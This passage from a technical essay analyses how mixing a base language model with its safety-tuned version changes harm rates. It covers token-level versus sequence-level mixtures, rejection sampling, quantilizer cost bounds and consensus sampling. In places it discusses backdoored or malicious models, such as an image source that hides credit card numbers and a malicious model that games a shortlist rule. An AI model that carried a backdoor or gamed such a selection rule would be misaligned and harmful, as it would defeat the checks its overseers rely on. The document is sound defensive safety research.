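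The results on copying are hard to transfer to harm. To copy a long passage, the mixture must repeatedly choose the memorized token, and the chance of that shrinks with every token, whereas a harmful answer may depend on one choice. In the locked car example, a budget of 1.5 nats, which gave high protection against copying, lets "Smash" start a third of the answers. Once an answer has begun that way, the tuned model may continue it, and the remaining tokens then use almost none of the budget.

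The tuned model is also much less safe than a model trained without a particular novel. The tuned Llama model in the *ALIGNBEAM* tests had a harm rate of 4.8% on one set of harmful requests. At that rate, a KL limit of about 3 nats for the whole answer permits harm every time. With a limit of 1.5 nats per token, the guarantee stops limiting the harm rate by the third token. Even a worst-case limit of 1 nat for the whole answer allows a harm rate of 13%.

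The prefix debt might not help either. It depends on prompt tokens that are much more likely under the risky model than under the safe one, which is a reasonable sign of memorized text. But there is no obvious reason why the words of a dangerous request would be much more likely under a base model than under its tuned version. A developer could instead set the debt with a separate detector of harmful requests. The tuned model would then have to generate the first few tokens, which often determine whether it refuses, and the limit on divergence would still hold.

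Banking unused budget could cause trouble on its own. The tuned and base models may agree closely for the first hundred tokens of an answer, so the program saves most of its budget and can then follow the base model freely at the first serious disagreement. That disagreement might be over an unusual step in a proof, which is what the developer wanted from the base model, or it might come where the tuned model would have stopped giving dangerous advice. The budget measures only the size of the disagreement, so the program treats both cases the same way.

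## Which probability distribution is sampled

The derivations of DeRa and emulated fine-tuning, unlike the proof for Anchored Decoding, describe the sequence-level mixture. Both methods mix at each token, which only approximates that mixture. But token-level mixing also defines a distribution, and its probabilities are much easier to compute than those of the sequence-level mixture.

### One normalizer or many

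At each position, the program combines the two models' probabilities for every possible next token and divides by the total, the step normalizer. Write W(y) for the product of all the step normalizers along an answer y, and Tλ for the distribution that token-level mixing samples from. Then

Tλ(y) = P0(y)^(1−λ) × P1(y)^λ / W(y).

The program has computed every factor of an answer's probability by the time it finishes generating the answer, so finding the exact probability requires no further model runs. For an answer from another source, it only has to run both models over the text once.

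The sequence-level mixture Pλ has the same numerator but divides it by a single constant, Z, for all answers. Computing Z means summing over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 answers of 100 tokens. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, for the related case of one model raised to a power, that the two distributions agree only if W(y) is the same for every answer. Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, call the effect of rescaling at every step local normalization distortion.

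For example, suppose answers have two tokens. The first is a or b, and both models give each a probability of 0.5. The models also assign the same probabilities to what follows a. After b, the base model gives the two continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the tuned model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. At λ = 0.5, each continuation of b has a combined weight of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, so the step normalizer there is 0.6. Every other step normalizer is 1, so Z is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

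| Answer | Token-level, λ = 0.5 | Sequence-level, λ = 0.5 | Token-level, λ = 2 | Sequence-level, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| b, then the base model's favourite | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.0007 | 0.0012 |
| b, then the tuned model's favourite | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.4993 | 0.889 |
| All answers starting with b | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.89 |

Token-level mixing keeps the probability of b at 0.5 for every λ, because the models agree about the first token and later tokens don't affect how it is sampled. Sequence-level mixing lowers the probability of openings that lead to disagreement when λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 2 it raises their probability, because one continuation of b is nine times as likely under the tuned model and extrapolation magnifies that ratio.

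*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect with GPT-2. To find physicists who were also authors, the researchers gave it the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and multiplied the resulting probabilities. Multiplying at each token put too much weight on vague completions such as "a great guy", whose words are individually plausible after both prompts, and too little on "Carl Sagan". The researchers then scored 200 completions with a prompt that asked directly for a physicist and author. The correlation with these scores was 0.96 when they multiplied the probabilities of whole answers and 0.09 when they multiplied at each token. This example uses a single pair of prompts, chosen as an illustration.

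### When a refusal and a harmful answer begin alike

The distortion can make a mixture more harmful than either of its models. Suppose someone asks for dangerous advice. The tuned model begins with "I" 90% of the time and then nearly always refuses ("I can't help with that"). The base model begins with "I" half of the time and then nearly always gives the advice ("I would start by..."). All other openings lead to harmless answers. With invented probabilities of 1% and 99.9% for giving the advice after "I", the harm rates are:

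| λ | Token-level mixing | Sequence-level mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 6% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.2 makes "I" more common because the tuned model gives it a higher probability. But the base model's probabilities for the next step are so concentrated that they still determine what follows, and the result is the base model's harmful continuation. The sequence-level mixture avoids this because the two models' predictions after "I" differ greatly, which reduces the weight of every answer that begins that way.

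The choice of distribution affects whether λ is a principled control. Raising λ never lowers the average implicit reward of tuning in the sequence-level mixture, but in this example token-level mixing lowers it from −2.8 at λ = 0 to −3.0 at λ = 0.2. The covariance formula for harm also describes Pλ, so a developer using it to estimate harm may get the wrong sign for the distribution that the program samples from. The developer can avoid this by sampling answers from the program and labelling them.

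### Exact samples by rejection

For λ between 0 and 1, there is a simple way to sample from the sequence-level mixture exactly. A weighted geometric mean is never larger than the corresponding arithmetic mean. The arithmetic means of two sets of probabilities sum to one, so each step normalizer is at most 1, and so is their product W(y). The program can therefore use W(y) as a probability. It draws an answer by token-level mixing, keeps it with probability W(y), and otherwise discards it and starts again. The chance of drawing and keeping y is

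Tλ(y) × W(y) = P0(y)^(1−λ) × P1(y)^λ,

which is the sequence-level mixture before rescaling. The kept answers follow Pλ exactly, and the program never needs to know Z.

In the two-token example at λ = 0.5, about 500 of every 1,000 draws start with a, and the program keeps them all. It keeps 300 of the 500 that start with b. The share of kept answers that start with b is then 300/800 = 0.375, as it should be. The acceptance rate is 0.8, which equals Z because the formula above sums to Z over all answers. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) includes the same result for a program that keeps only answers meeting a yes-or-no condition.

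The program can also decide in stages whether to keep an answer, continuing past each position with probability equal to the step normalizer there. The overall chance of keeping an answer is the same, but the program abandons most rejected answers early.

Even so, the method becomes impractical for long answers, because the normalizers multiply. If they have a geometric mean of 0.99 over a typical 500-token answer, the program keeps about 0.7% of its draws. At 0.95, it keeps about 7 in a trillion. A few large disagreements between the models have the same effect. In the locked car example at λ = 0.5, the normalizer for the first token is 0.61. Ten disagreements of that size leave fewer than 1 draw in 100, and 40 leave about 3 in a billion.

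Above λ = 1, the step normalizers are at least 1 and can be arbitrarily large, so W(y) is no longer a probability. *Diffusion Language Model Parallel Decoding via Product-of-Experts Bridge* (2026) states that rejection sampling requires a constant upper bound on the ratio of any output's probability under the target to its probability under the distribution the program draws from. In the two-token example, W(y) never exceeds 8.1, so the program could keep each answer with probability W(y)/8.1. For two real language models and long answers, any such bound is likely to be so high that the program would reject almost everything. Proxy-tuning has the same problem at any positive α, because dividing by the small base model's probabilities can also push the normalizers above 1.

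### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo weights partial answers against each other instead of rejecting them outright. The program writes several answers in parallel and gives each a weight. If it chooses tokens by token-level mixing, it multiplies each answer's weight by that answer's step normalizer at every step. When a few answers hold most of the weight, the program resamples by copying answers with high weights, dropping answers with low weights and making the weights equal again. At the end, it picks one answer at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

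With ten partial answers in the two-token example, about five start with a and have a weight of 1, and about five start with b and have a weight of 0.6, so b's share of the weight is 3/8, the correct 0.375. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) use this method to sample from a single model's whole-answer probabilities raised to a power. They prove that, among rules that don't look ahead, rescaling at each token is the best way to propose the next one, because the weight then depends only on the text so far and not on which token the program draws.

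Chan and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo to sample from several kinds of mixture, including the geometric one. They usually mix the same tuned model under two prompts and generate ten answers in parallel. With equal weights, the geometric mixture raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at sorting words from 37.1% with the better prompt alone to 41.2%. They describe the improvements as consistent apart from one multiple-choice test, but Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell from 84.8% to 77.2%. Sequential Monte Carlo accounts for only part of any gain. On word sorting with Phi-4, plain token-level mixing scored 26.2% and sequential Monte Carlo 28.5%, with overlapping error ranges.

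Mixing adds moderate overhead when the models share a vocabulary. In one test with Llama, an answer took 1.9 seconds with token-level mixing, 4.6 seconds with ten parallel answers and 19.5 seconds with 75.

The method samples from the exact mixture only in the limit of infinitely many parallel answers. Chan and colleagues cite a theorem that plain importance sampling, the simpler method behind it, needs a number of samples exponential in the KL divergence between the target and the distribution it draws from. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) measured how badly the method can go wrong by running Power-SMC with 64 parallel answers and an exponent of 4. The effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted answers that would be as informative as the weighted ones, fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens of each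 resampling. By the end, the answers shared only six distinct beginnings.

Power-SMC still improves accuracy. Azizi and colleagues report 71.5% on the MATH500 benchmark with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 62.8% for ordinary sampling at a low temperature. But Talwar and colleagues largely reproduced such gains with a simpler rule that periodically keeps the most likely partial answers and copies them. This suggests Power-SMC works as a search for likely answers, even when it fails to sample them in the right proportions.

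The proportions matter most in a reference distribution. Sixty-four answers that share six beginnings are not 64 independent draws, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 needs hundreds of independent draws to estimate where its top 1% begins, so a developer would have to run the whole procedure once for each draw. The probability of getting a particular answer from a finite run also has no simple formula, because it depends on all the other answers the program might have generated alongside it. However, an exponent of 4 is a severe test, and interpolating between two similar models should make the weights less uneven.

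### Is the sequence-level mixture worth the trouble?

The sequence-level mixture is better justified in theory, but experiments don't clearly show that sampling from it works better. Talwar and colleagues trained a model to match the power distribution directly. It matched the distribution much more closely than the samplers did, but the accuracy gains over low-temperature sampling were noisy and depended on the model and the task.

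*Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) reports a similar result for methods that remove unlikely tokens. The usual versions rescale the remaining tokens' probabilities after each removal, whereas the global versions divide the probability of every answer by the same constant. The global versions did worse in most tests with Pythia models, and the paper suggests that the distortion caused by the usual rescaling may be useful.

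Token-level mixing can also imitate retraining well. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) trained separate models on different rewards and mixed their logits to predict the result of training on a combination of the rewards. In mathematics, the mixtures came within 1.3 percentage points of the retrained models' accuracy and within 15 tokens of their average length. The researchers say they haven't tested whether the method predicts rare failures, which is the main gap in all of this evidence.

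A cost bound needs only a reference distribution with well-defined probabilities and a known harm rate, so it doesn't require the sequence-level mixture. Token-level mixing has well-defined probabilities, and a developer can measure its harm rate, but it lacks the sequence-level mixture's optimality.

### Temperature, top-p and greedy decoding

The formula for Tλ(y) assumes that the program samples directly from the mixed probabilities, but developers usually adjust them first with sampling settings. *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying language models, makes the general point that bounds on probabilities apply to the distribution these settings produce, provided the settings stay the same throughout generation.

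Temperature divides every logit by a chosen number, so low temperatures favour likely tokens and high ones make the probabilities more even. Top-p is another name for nucleus sampling, with p as the total probability that the kept tokens must reach. In the locked car example at λ = 0.5:

| Setting | Smash | Call | Sorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 5.7% | 69.0% | 25.4% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.6% | 87.6% | 11.8% |
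| Temperature 2 | 15.1% | 52.8% | 32.0% |
| Top-p of 95%, after mixing | 5.7% | 69.0% | 25.4% |
| Top-p of 95%, on each model before mixing | 0 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| Always the likeliest token | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Changing the temperature can therefore affect harm as much as changing λ. Temperature is a form of logit mixing. Halving it doubles the logits, which is the same as setting λ = 2 with a base model that gives every token an equal logit. It also causes the same distortion. In an example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), a model starts with the token *a* 60% of the time, after which one continuation is very likely, and with *b* 40% of the time, after which all continuations are equally likely. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives those starting with *b* a total probability of 21%, but sampling each token at a temperature of 0.5 gives them 31%. *Reasoning with Sampling*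 (2025) explains that low temperatures favour tokens with many mediocre continuations over tokens with a few very likely ones.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that temperature leaves every token with some probability, while top-p and similar rules reduce some to zero. With top-p, it matters whether the rule is applied before or after mixing. "Call" and "Sorry" have a combined probability of 94.4% after mixing, just below the 95% threshold, so "Smash" stays. They have 99.8% under the tuned model alone, so applying top-p to each model before mixing removes "Smash".

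Top-p also makes the answers it doesn't rule out more likely. At 95%, each remaining token's probability can rise by a factor of up to 1/0.95. Over 500 tokens, an answer can become up to about 140 billion times more likely than without top-p. A developer who measures harm with top-p off therefore can't apply a cost bound to a system that has it on. The cutoff in contrastive decoding raises probabilities in the same way.

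Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, so it puts all the probability on one answer per prompt. The proxy-tuning results on toxicity came from greedy decoding, so they don't show how often sampled answers would be toxic. Most of the language-model results in *PoEM* also came from greedy decoding, but its mathematics results did not.

### How the text is divided

The two-token example also shows why the vocabulary matters. If each answer were a single token, the program would rescale only once, and token-level mixing would give b its sequence-level share of 0.375. Splitting the same text into two tokens raises this share to 0.5. Hayase and colleagues combine models with different vocabularies by mixing at the byte level, which splits text into even smaller pieces and so gives the program more chances to lose information about what comes later. Chan and colleagues also work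 with bytes when vocabularies differ, and use sequential Monte Carlo to correct for this loss. That took between 76 and 155 seconds per answer with ten answers in parallel.

Even one model can assign different probabilities to the same text, depending on how the text is split into tokens. Hayase and colleagues give the example of "Hello world", which is normally two tokens for OLMo2-1B. After "Hello", the model gives " world" a probability of 3%. After the tokens "Hello" and " wor", it gives "ld" only 0.05%, because the word was never split there in training.

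Harm depends on the text, not on how it is split into tokens, so the relevant probability is the sum over all token sequences that spell the same text. The probability of a single sequence can underestimate this sum. The byte-level method computes the sum but leaves out sequences that the tokenizer would never produce. A developer can also treat each token sequence as a separate output, because a density-ratio bound that holds for each sequence also holds for their sum.

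### Whether generation ends

All of these formulas are valid only if the probabilities of finished answers add up to one. They add up to less than one if the program has a nonzero chance of writing forever. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) calls a model tight if that chance is zero. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) points out that a decoding method can cause the problem by making the end marker less likely than it is under the model.

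Mixing logits can make stopping unlikely even where both models would probably stop. Suppose the base model ends a text with one special token and the tuned model ends its answers with another. At the end of an answer, each model gives its own end token a probability of 90% and the other's one in a million, and they agree about the remaining tokens. At λ = 0.5, the two end tokens together have a probability of only 1.9%. The developer can fix this by merging the two end tokens before mixing.

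If the logits stay within a fixed range, the end-of-sequence token has a minimum probability at every step, so sampling from the token-level mixture is certain to stop eventually for any λ. Top-p and contrastive cutoffs remove this guarantee because they can exclude the token at every step.

A more serious problem with the sequence-level mixture is that it may not exist above λ = 1. Suppose the base model has a 50% chance of ending its answer at each step, the tuned model has a 10% chance, and they otherwise agree. At λ = 2, the total weight of answers of a given length grows by a factor of 0.9²/0.5 = 1.62 with each extra token. The sum Z over all lengths is therefore infinite, and the weights cannot be normalized into probabilities. Chan and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring Z to be finite. Token-level mixing at λ = 2 still works here and produces answers that average 82 tokens,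 compared with 10 for the tuned model and 2 for the base model.

In practice, programs stop generating at a maximum length. This makes every sum finite, but the sequence-level mixture in this example would then put nearly all its probability on answers close to that length. A length limit also produces unfinished answers. A developer measuring harm has to count these as outputs, because dangerous instructions can be useful without their last sentence.

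## Cost bounds when the reference is a mixture

A quantilizer's 1/q bound applies to any mixture that a program can sample from, but the resulting limit on the quantilizer's expected harm depends on the mixture's own expected harm. Anchored Decoding limits the mixture's harm with a budget set in advance. If the mixture uses a fixed weight λ, the developer has to derive a limit from the two models' harm rates or measure the mixture's harm directly.

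### What the two models' harm rates imply

Write E0[c] and E1[c] for the expected harm of the base and tuned models. For an arithmetic mixture, a direct calculation gives the exact answer, because averaging two sets of probabilities also averages their expected costs:

expected harm = (1 − λ) × E0[c] + λ × E1[c].

Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times and the tuned model once in 100,000. With equal weights, the mixture gives one about 0.05% of the time, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most about 5% of the time. Raising the tuned model's weight λ to 0.9 lowers that bound to about 1.1%, most of which still comes from the base model.

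For the sequence-level geometric mixture with λ between 0 and 1, the calculation gives a ceiling instead of an exact value. Before rescaling, the mixture's harm is the sum over all answers of c(y) × P0(y)^(1−λ) × P1(y)^λ. Each term equals (c(y) × P0(y))^(1−λ) × (c(y) × P1(y))^λ. By Hölder's inequality, a standard result about sums of products, the total is at most E0[c]^(1−λ) × E1[c]^λ. Dividing by the normalizer gives

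expected harm under Pλ ≤ E0[c]^(1−λ) × E1[c]^λ / Z.

With the same two models and λ = 0.5, the numerator is 0.01%, a fifth of the arithmetic mixture's harm rate. But Z is at most 1, so dividing by it can only raise the ceiling. If Z shrinks by 1% per token, 1/Z is about 7.5 after 200 tokens and the ceiling is 0.075%, which is above the arithmetic mixture's 0.05%. If Z shrinks by 5% per token, 1/Z is about 28,500 and the ceiling is about 285%.

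Z measures how much the two models overlap. Vyas and colleagues note that at λ = 0.5 it equals one minus the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. A developer can estimate Z from the acceptance rate of rejection sampling, unless it is so small that the program accepts almost nothing. In that case there is a cruder limit:

1/Z ≤ exp(λ × KL(P0 ‖ P1)).

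This follows because Z is the average of (P1/P0)^λ under P0, and the average of an exponential is never below the exponential of the average. For a divergence of 0.1 nats per token, λ = 0.5 and 200 tokens, this limit is e^10, or about 22,000.

The ceiling doesn't apply to token-level mixing, which divides each answer's weight by W(y), the product of that answer's step normalizers, instead of by Z. In the earlier example of a refusal and a harmful answer that both begin with "I", the two models' harm rates of 50% and 0.9% combine to 6.7% at λ = 0.5. Dividing by Z = 0.31 gives the sequence-level mixture's harm rate of 22%, and dividing by W = 0.12 gives the token-level rate of 57%. With many harmful answers, a ceiling for token-level mixing depends on the smallest W(y) among them. Finding it would require searching every harmful answer, which is infeasible, so the formula gives no usable ceiling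 for the distribution that most programs sample from.

When λ > 1, Hölder's inequality reverses, so it gives a lower bound on the mixture's harm before normalization but no upper bound. For example, if the base model gives one harmful answer a probability of one in a billion, the tuned model gives it one in 100,000, and the models otherwise agree, then at λ = 2 the answer's weight before normalization is the tuned probability squared divided by the base probability, which is 0.1. After normalization, the mixture gives that answer about 9% of the time.

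### Harm that both models share

A geometric mixture can be more harmful than both of its models even when the program samples from the sequence-level version exactly. Suppose a prompt has two safe answers, A and B, and one harmful answer, H:

| Answer | Base model | Tuned model | Arithmetic, λ = 0.5 | Geometric, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe A | 98% | 1% | 49.5% | 47.6% |
| Safe B | 1% | 98% | 49.5% | 47.6% |
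| Harmful H | 1% | 1% | 1% | 4.8% |

The geometric mean of 98% and 1% is 9.9%, so A and B lose most of their combined weight. H keeps its full 1% because both models give it that probability. The weights add up to Z = 0.208, and dividing by Z raises H to 4.8%. With q = 0.05, a quantilizer gives the harmful answer at most 20% of the time if its reference is either model or the arithmetic mixture, and at most 96% of the time if its reference is the geometric mixture.

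This is the worst case that Hölder's inequality allows. More generally, let Z_harm be the normalizer for mixing the two models' distributions over harmful answers alone, and Z_safe the same for harmless answers. Then

odds of harm under Pλ = (base odds)^(1−λ) × (tuned odds)^λ × Z_harm / Z_safe.

In the table, Z_harm is 1 and Z_safe is 0.2, so mixing makes the odds of harm five times the geometric mean of the two models' odds. Mixing lowers the odds below that mean only if the models overlap less on harmful answers than on harmless ones.

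A case like the one in the table could arise if both models repeat a popular medical myth in the same words, while the tuned model writes its harmless answers as lists and the base model writes them as forum posts. Differences in style can matter a lot over a long answer. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, point out that even different punctuation habits might add up, although a good model may follow the convention already used in the text. If such differences reduced Z_safe to 0.01 while both models still gave the myth a probability of 1%, the myth would make up half of the mixture's answers.

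Harm that only one of the models produces behaves very differently. The next table, again with λ = 0.5, compares models that share their harmless answers with models that prefer different ones, as in the example above.

| Who gives the harmful answer | Harmless answers | Base | Tuned | Arithmetic | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | Different | 1% | 1% | 1% | 4.8% |
| Base model only | Shared | 1% | 0.0001% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
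| Base model only | Different | 1% | 0.0001% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The same suppression applies to harm that tuning introduced. Suppose 1% of the base model's answers are crude abuse and 1% of the tuned model's are flattering falsehoods, each model produces the other's kind of harm once in a million answers, and they share their harmless answers. Either model alone is harmful 1% of the time, and so is the arithmetic mixture, but the geometric mixture is harmful 0.02% of the time. This is a good reason to mix logits if the two models have different faults. However, many of a model's faults come from pretraining, and tuning may not remove those that the people rating its answers didn't notice.

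### Coverage at a fixed level of harm

The same arithmetic applies to good answers. If a good answer has a probability of 10^−3 under the base model and 10^−9 under the tuned model, an equal geometric mixture gives it 10^−6 before rescaling, and an equal arithmetic mixture gives it 5 × 10^−4. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise these probabilities to at most 0.01% and 5%, respectively. Dividing by a small Z would increase the good answer's probability under the geometric mixture, but it would increase the probability of every harmful answer by the same factor.

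To compare references fairly, we have to let q vary too, since a safer reference allows a smaller q. Suppose the developer wants to guarantee a harm rate of at most L, and the reference has a harm rate of h, no higher than L. The smallest q that the bound allows is h/L. If useful answers have probability p under the reference, the quantilizer can then raise that to at most

p / q = L × p / h.

The best reference has the highest ratio of useful answers to harmful ones, as long as the developer can use the smallest allowed q. Z cancels from this ratio. Everitt and colleagues reach a similar condition in their work on corrupted rewards, where quantilization may be more robust if high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

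For answers that essentially only the base model gives, arithmetic mixing multiplies the probabilities of useful and harmful answers by the same factor, 1 − λ, so their ratio stays the same. The developer could get the same limits from the base model alone with a larger q. Geometric mixing changes the ratio, and improves it if tuning suppressed harmful answers more than useful ones.

Suppose tuning cuts harmful answers from 1% to 0.0001% and useful ones from 0.1% to 0.001%, both models share their other answers, and L is 1%:

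| Reference | Harmful | Useful | Smallest q | Useful answers, at most | The same with q no smaller than 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Arithmetic, λ = 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Geometric, λ = 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| Tuned model | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.0001 | 10% | 0.1% |

The tuned model has the best ratio, but using it fully requires q = 0.0001, which means at least 10,000 draws per answer. A developer limited to about 100 draws does ten times better with the geometric mixture than with either model.

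The best reference depends on how tuning changed the probability of useful answers. If tuning had cut it from 10^−3 to 10^−9, the ceiling would be 0.1% with the base model, 0.01% with the geometric mixture and 0.001% with the tuned model, so the base model would be best. When there is one kind of harmful answer and one kind of useful answer, the ratio only rises or only falls as λ goes from 0 to 1, so an intermediate weight can be best only because sampling costs money. With several kinds of harm, an intermediate weight can have the best ratio. This would happen in the example of crude abuse and flattering falsehoods if both models gave useful answers equally often.

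The smallest q that the harm limit allows isn't always the best choice. The essay *when to use quantilization* argues that plain sampling from the reference is better unless some fairly common outputs are much better than typical ones.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues designed a method for combining models to limit harm. Their algorithm takes k models, the number s of them that the developer hopes are safe, and a maximum number of rounds R. In each round, it picks a model at random and draws a complete answer from it. It computes the answer's probability under all k models, then accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains.

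The chance of returning a particular answer y in any one round is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it. That is never more than the average over any other s models, including the safest ones. Adding up over harmful answers and over rounds gives

probability of harm ≤ R × average harm rate of the safest s models.

The algorithm can be run without knowing which models are safe or which answers are harmful. Kalai and colleagues note that the result extends to bounded non-negative costs. They also prove that no other rule can lower either worst-case risk or abstention without raising the other.

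With a base model and its tuned version, s can be 1 or 2. At s = 2 the algorithm accepts every draw, so it samples from an arithmetic mixture. At s = 1 the chance of returning an answer in each round is the smaller of the probabilities the two models give it, so the harm rate is at most R times the lower of the two models' harm rates. In the example where only the base model gives the harmful answer and the models share the harmless answers, one round gives a harm rate of 0.0001%, one hundredth of the geometric mixture's, and the algorithm abstains only 1% of the time.

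Shared harm is still a problem. In the example with answers A, B and H, the smaller probability is 1% for all three, so a round ends without an answer 97% of the time. With R = 100, the algorithm still abstains about 5% of the time and gives the harmful answer 32% of the time. This is within the guarantee, because the bound on the probability of a harmful answer is 100 times 1%, or 100%. Abstentions also count as safe under the guarantee, but a third of the answers the algorithm returns are harmful.

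Kalai and colleagues' method does even worse on coverage. A good answer with probabilities of 10^−3 and 10^−9 under the two models has only a 10^−9 chance of being returned in each round. They accept this because a model with uniquely brilliant answers could also be the malicious one. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST approved and that turned out to contain a backdoor from the National Security Agency. Their argument makes sense for independently developed models, any of which someone might have sabotaged. It is weaker for a base model and its tuned version, because the developer already knows which one is more likely to give harmful answers and mixes it in to recover answers that the other has lost. The two also share their pretraining, so a backdoor planted there could survive in both.

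The algorithm may also abstain more often when answers are long. Over R rounds, it abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, where Z is now the chance of accepting an answer in one round. Kalai and colleagues warn that ordinary language models may overlap very little on long texts, which would make Z small. If Z is one in a million, the algorithm needs around a million rounds to answer most of the time, and the upper bound on harm grows by the same factor. They expect more overlap for tightly specified outputs such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.

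The guarantee against frequent abstention also requires a majority of the models to be safe, so with two models, both must be. With three models, if the two safe ones overlap by 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Getting this bound below 10% takes 22 rounds, and the harm rate can then be up to 22 times the safe models' average.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on image generation with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every image. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none across 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With so few prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely.

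### Removing the option to abstain

A successor in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) always returns something. If all R rounds fail, it makes a shortlist of the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance. From these it returns the one with the highest total probability under the models that favour it most. The limit on harm becomes

R × average harm rate of the safest s models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

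where ρ is the chance that this last step returns a harmful answer. The paper treats the second term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks exponentially as R grows. That is true for a fixed Z, but if Z is one in a million and R is 100, the last step decides almost every answer, and the limit is close to ρ. The last step may also be easy to exploit. When R is no larger than s, the shortlist contains every rejected answer, so a malicious model can win by giving its own answer a probability close to 1.

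The experiments simulated unsafe models by perturbing the output probabilities of real ones. When fewer than half of the models were unsafe, the "safe rate", or share of runs that returned an answer from a safe model, was 82.9% for the new method and 20.4% for consensus sampling. Consensus sampling scored low mainly because it abstained in 71.8% of runs. By subtraction, it returned an answer from an unsafe model in 7.8% of runs, compared with 17.1% for the new method, so it was safer if abstaining is acceptable. These rates don't measure harm, because either kind of model can give harmful or harmless answers.

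### Measuring the mixture directly

Every ceiling derived from the two models' harm rates depends on someone having measured those rates. It is usually simpler to measure the mixture itself, with the same λ, temperature and length limit that the developer will use. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, do this for a single model with a fixed prompt and a classifier that labels answers as harmful or harmless. They use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. If none of n independent answers is harmful, the upper end of the interval is

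1 − (α/2)^(1/n),

where α is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true rate. At α = 0.05 this is roughly 3.7/n, so 1,000 harmless answers in a row show only that the harm rate is below about 0.37%. The settings matter here as well. In the researchers' own example, the same model and prompt produced no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

Suppose a developer with q = 0.01 wants to guarantee a harm rate of at most 1%. The mixture's harm rate must then be below one in 10,000, and showing this takes about 37,000 answers with no harmful ones. Using the Hölder ceiling would take more. If the base model's rate is one in 1,000, λ is 0.5 and Z is close to 1, the tuned model's rate must be below one in 100,000, and showing this takes about 370,000 answers with no harmful ones. However, the Hölder ceiling uses the same two harm rates for every λ, so a developer who changes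 λ only has to estimate Z again. The ceiling applies only to the sequence-level mixture.

The developer could also test the optimized system instead of the reference. About 370 harmless outputs from Best-of-100 would show that its harm rate is below 1%. Each output takes 100 draws, so the total is again 37,000 draws, but the classifier has to label only 370 answers. But this result applies only to the score used in the test. Once a developer has measured the reference's harm rate, the cost bound covers every score, including one introduced later or one that turns out to reward harm. This is the main reason to keep the bound even when the finished system is easy to test.

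Direct measurement has limitations that more samples don't fix. A classifier that overlooks some kind of harm will count outputs with that harm as harmless, however large n is. A rate measured on one prompt is weak evidence about the rate on others, but a developer can average over a sample of expected prompts, because the 1/q bound holds for each prompt and therefore for the average.

A lower bound on the harm rate can save some of this work by ruling out a bad λ early. Nazeri and colleagues assume that once part of an answer is harmful, every continuation is harmful too. Their program searches for harmful openings and adds up their probabilities, which gives a total no higher than the true harm rate. To find such openings faster, the program pushes the model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. It still computes their probabilities under the original model,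 so the bound is valid even if the search works badly. The same method could work for token-level mixing, because a program can compute the probability of any opening. If it found harmful openings with a total probability of 0.1%, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could not guarantee a harm rate below 10%.

Importance sampling might reduce the number of samples needed to estimate how often rare harms occur. Nazeri and colleagues cite earlier work that samples answers from an unsafe version of a model and reweights them to estimate how often the safe version gives them. With a mixture, the base model can serve as the unsafe version, as it did in the estimates based on the covariance formula for λ. If the base model gives a harmful answer once in 100 samples, 1,000 samples from it contain about ten. If the mixture gives one once in 10,000, the same number of samples from it probably contains none.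 The estimate has no guarantee, and the method can badly underestimate harms that tuning introduced, because the base model hardly ever produces them.

*ProbGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that uses a model's probabilities for the text so far to predict how likely the rest of the answer is to be unsafe. It was trained on risks estimated by repeated sampling. It could help a developer find prompts that need more testing, but its predictions can't replace the measured harm rate in a cost bound.

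### No published proposal

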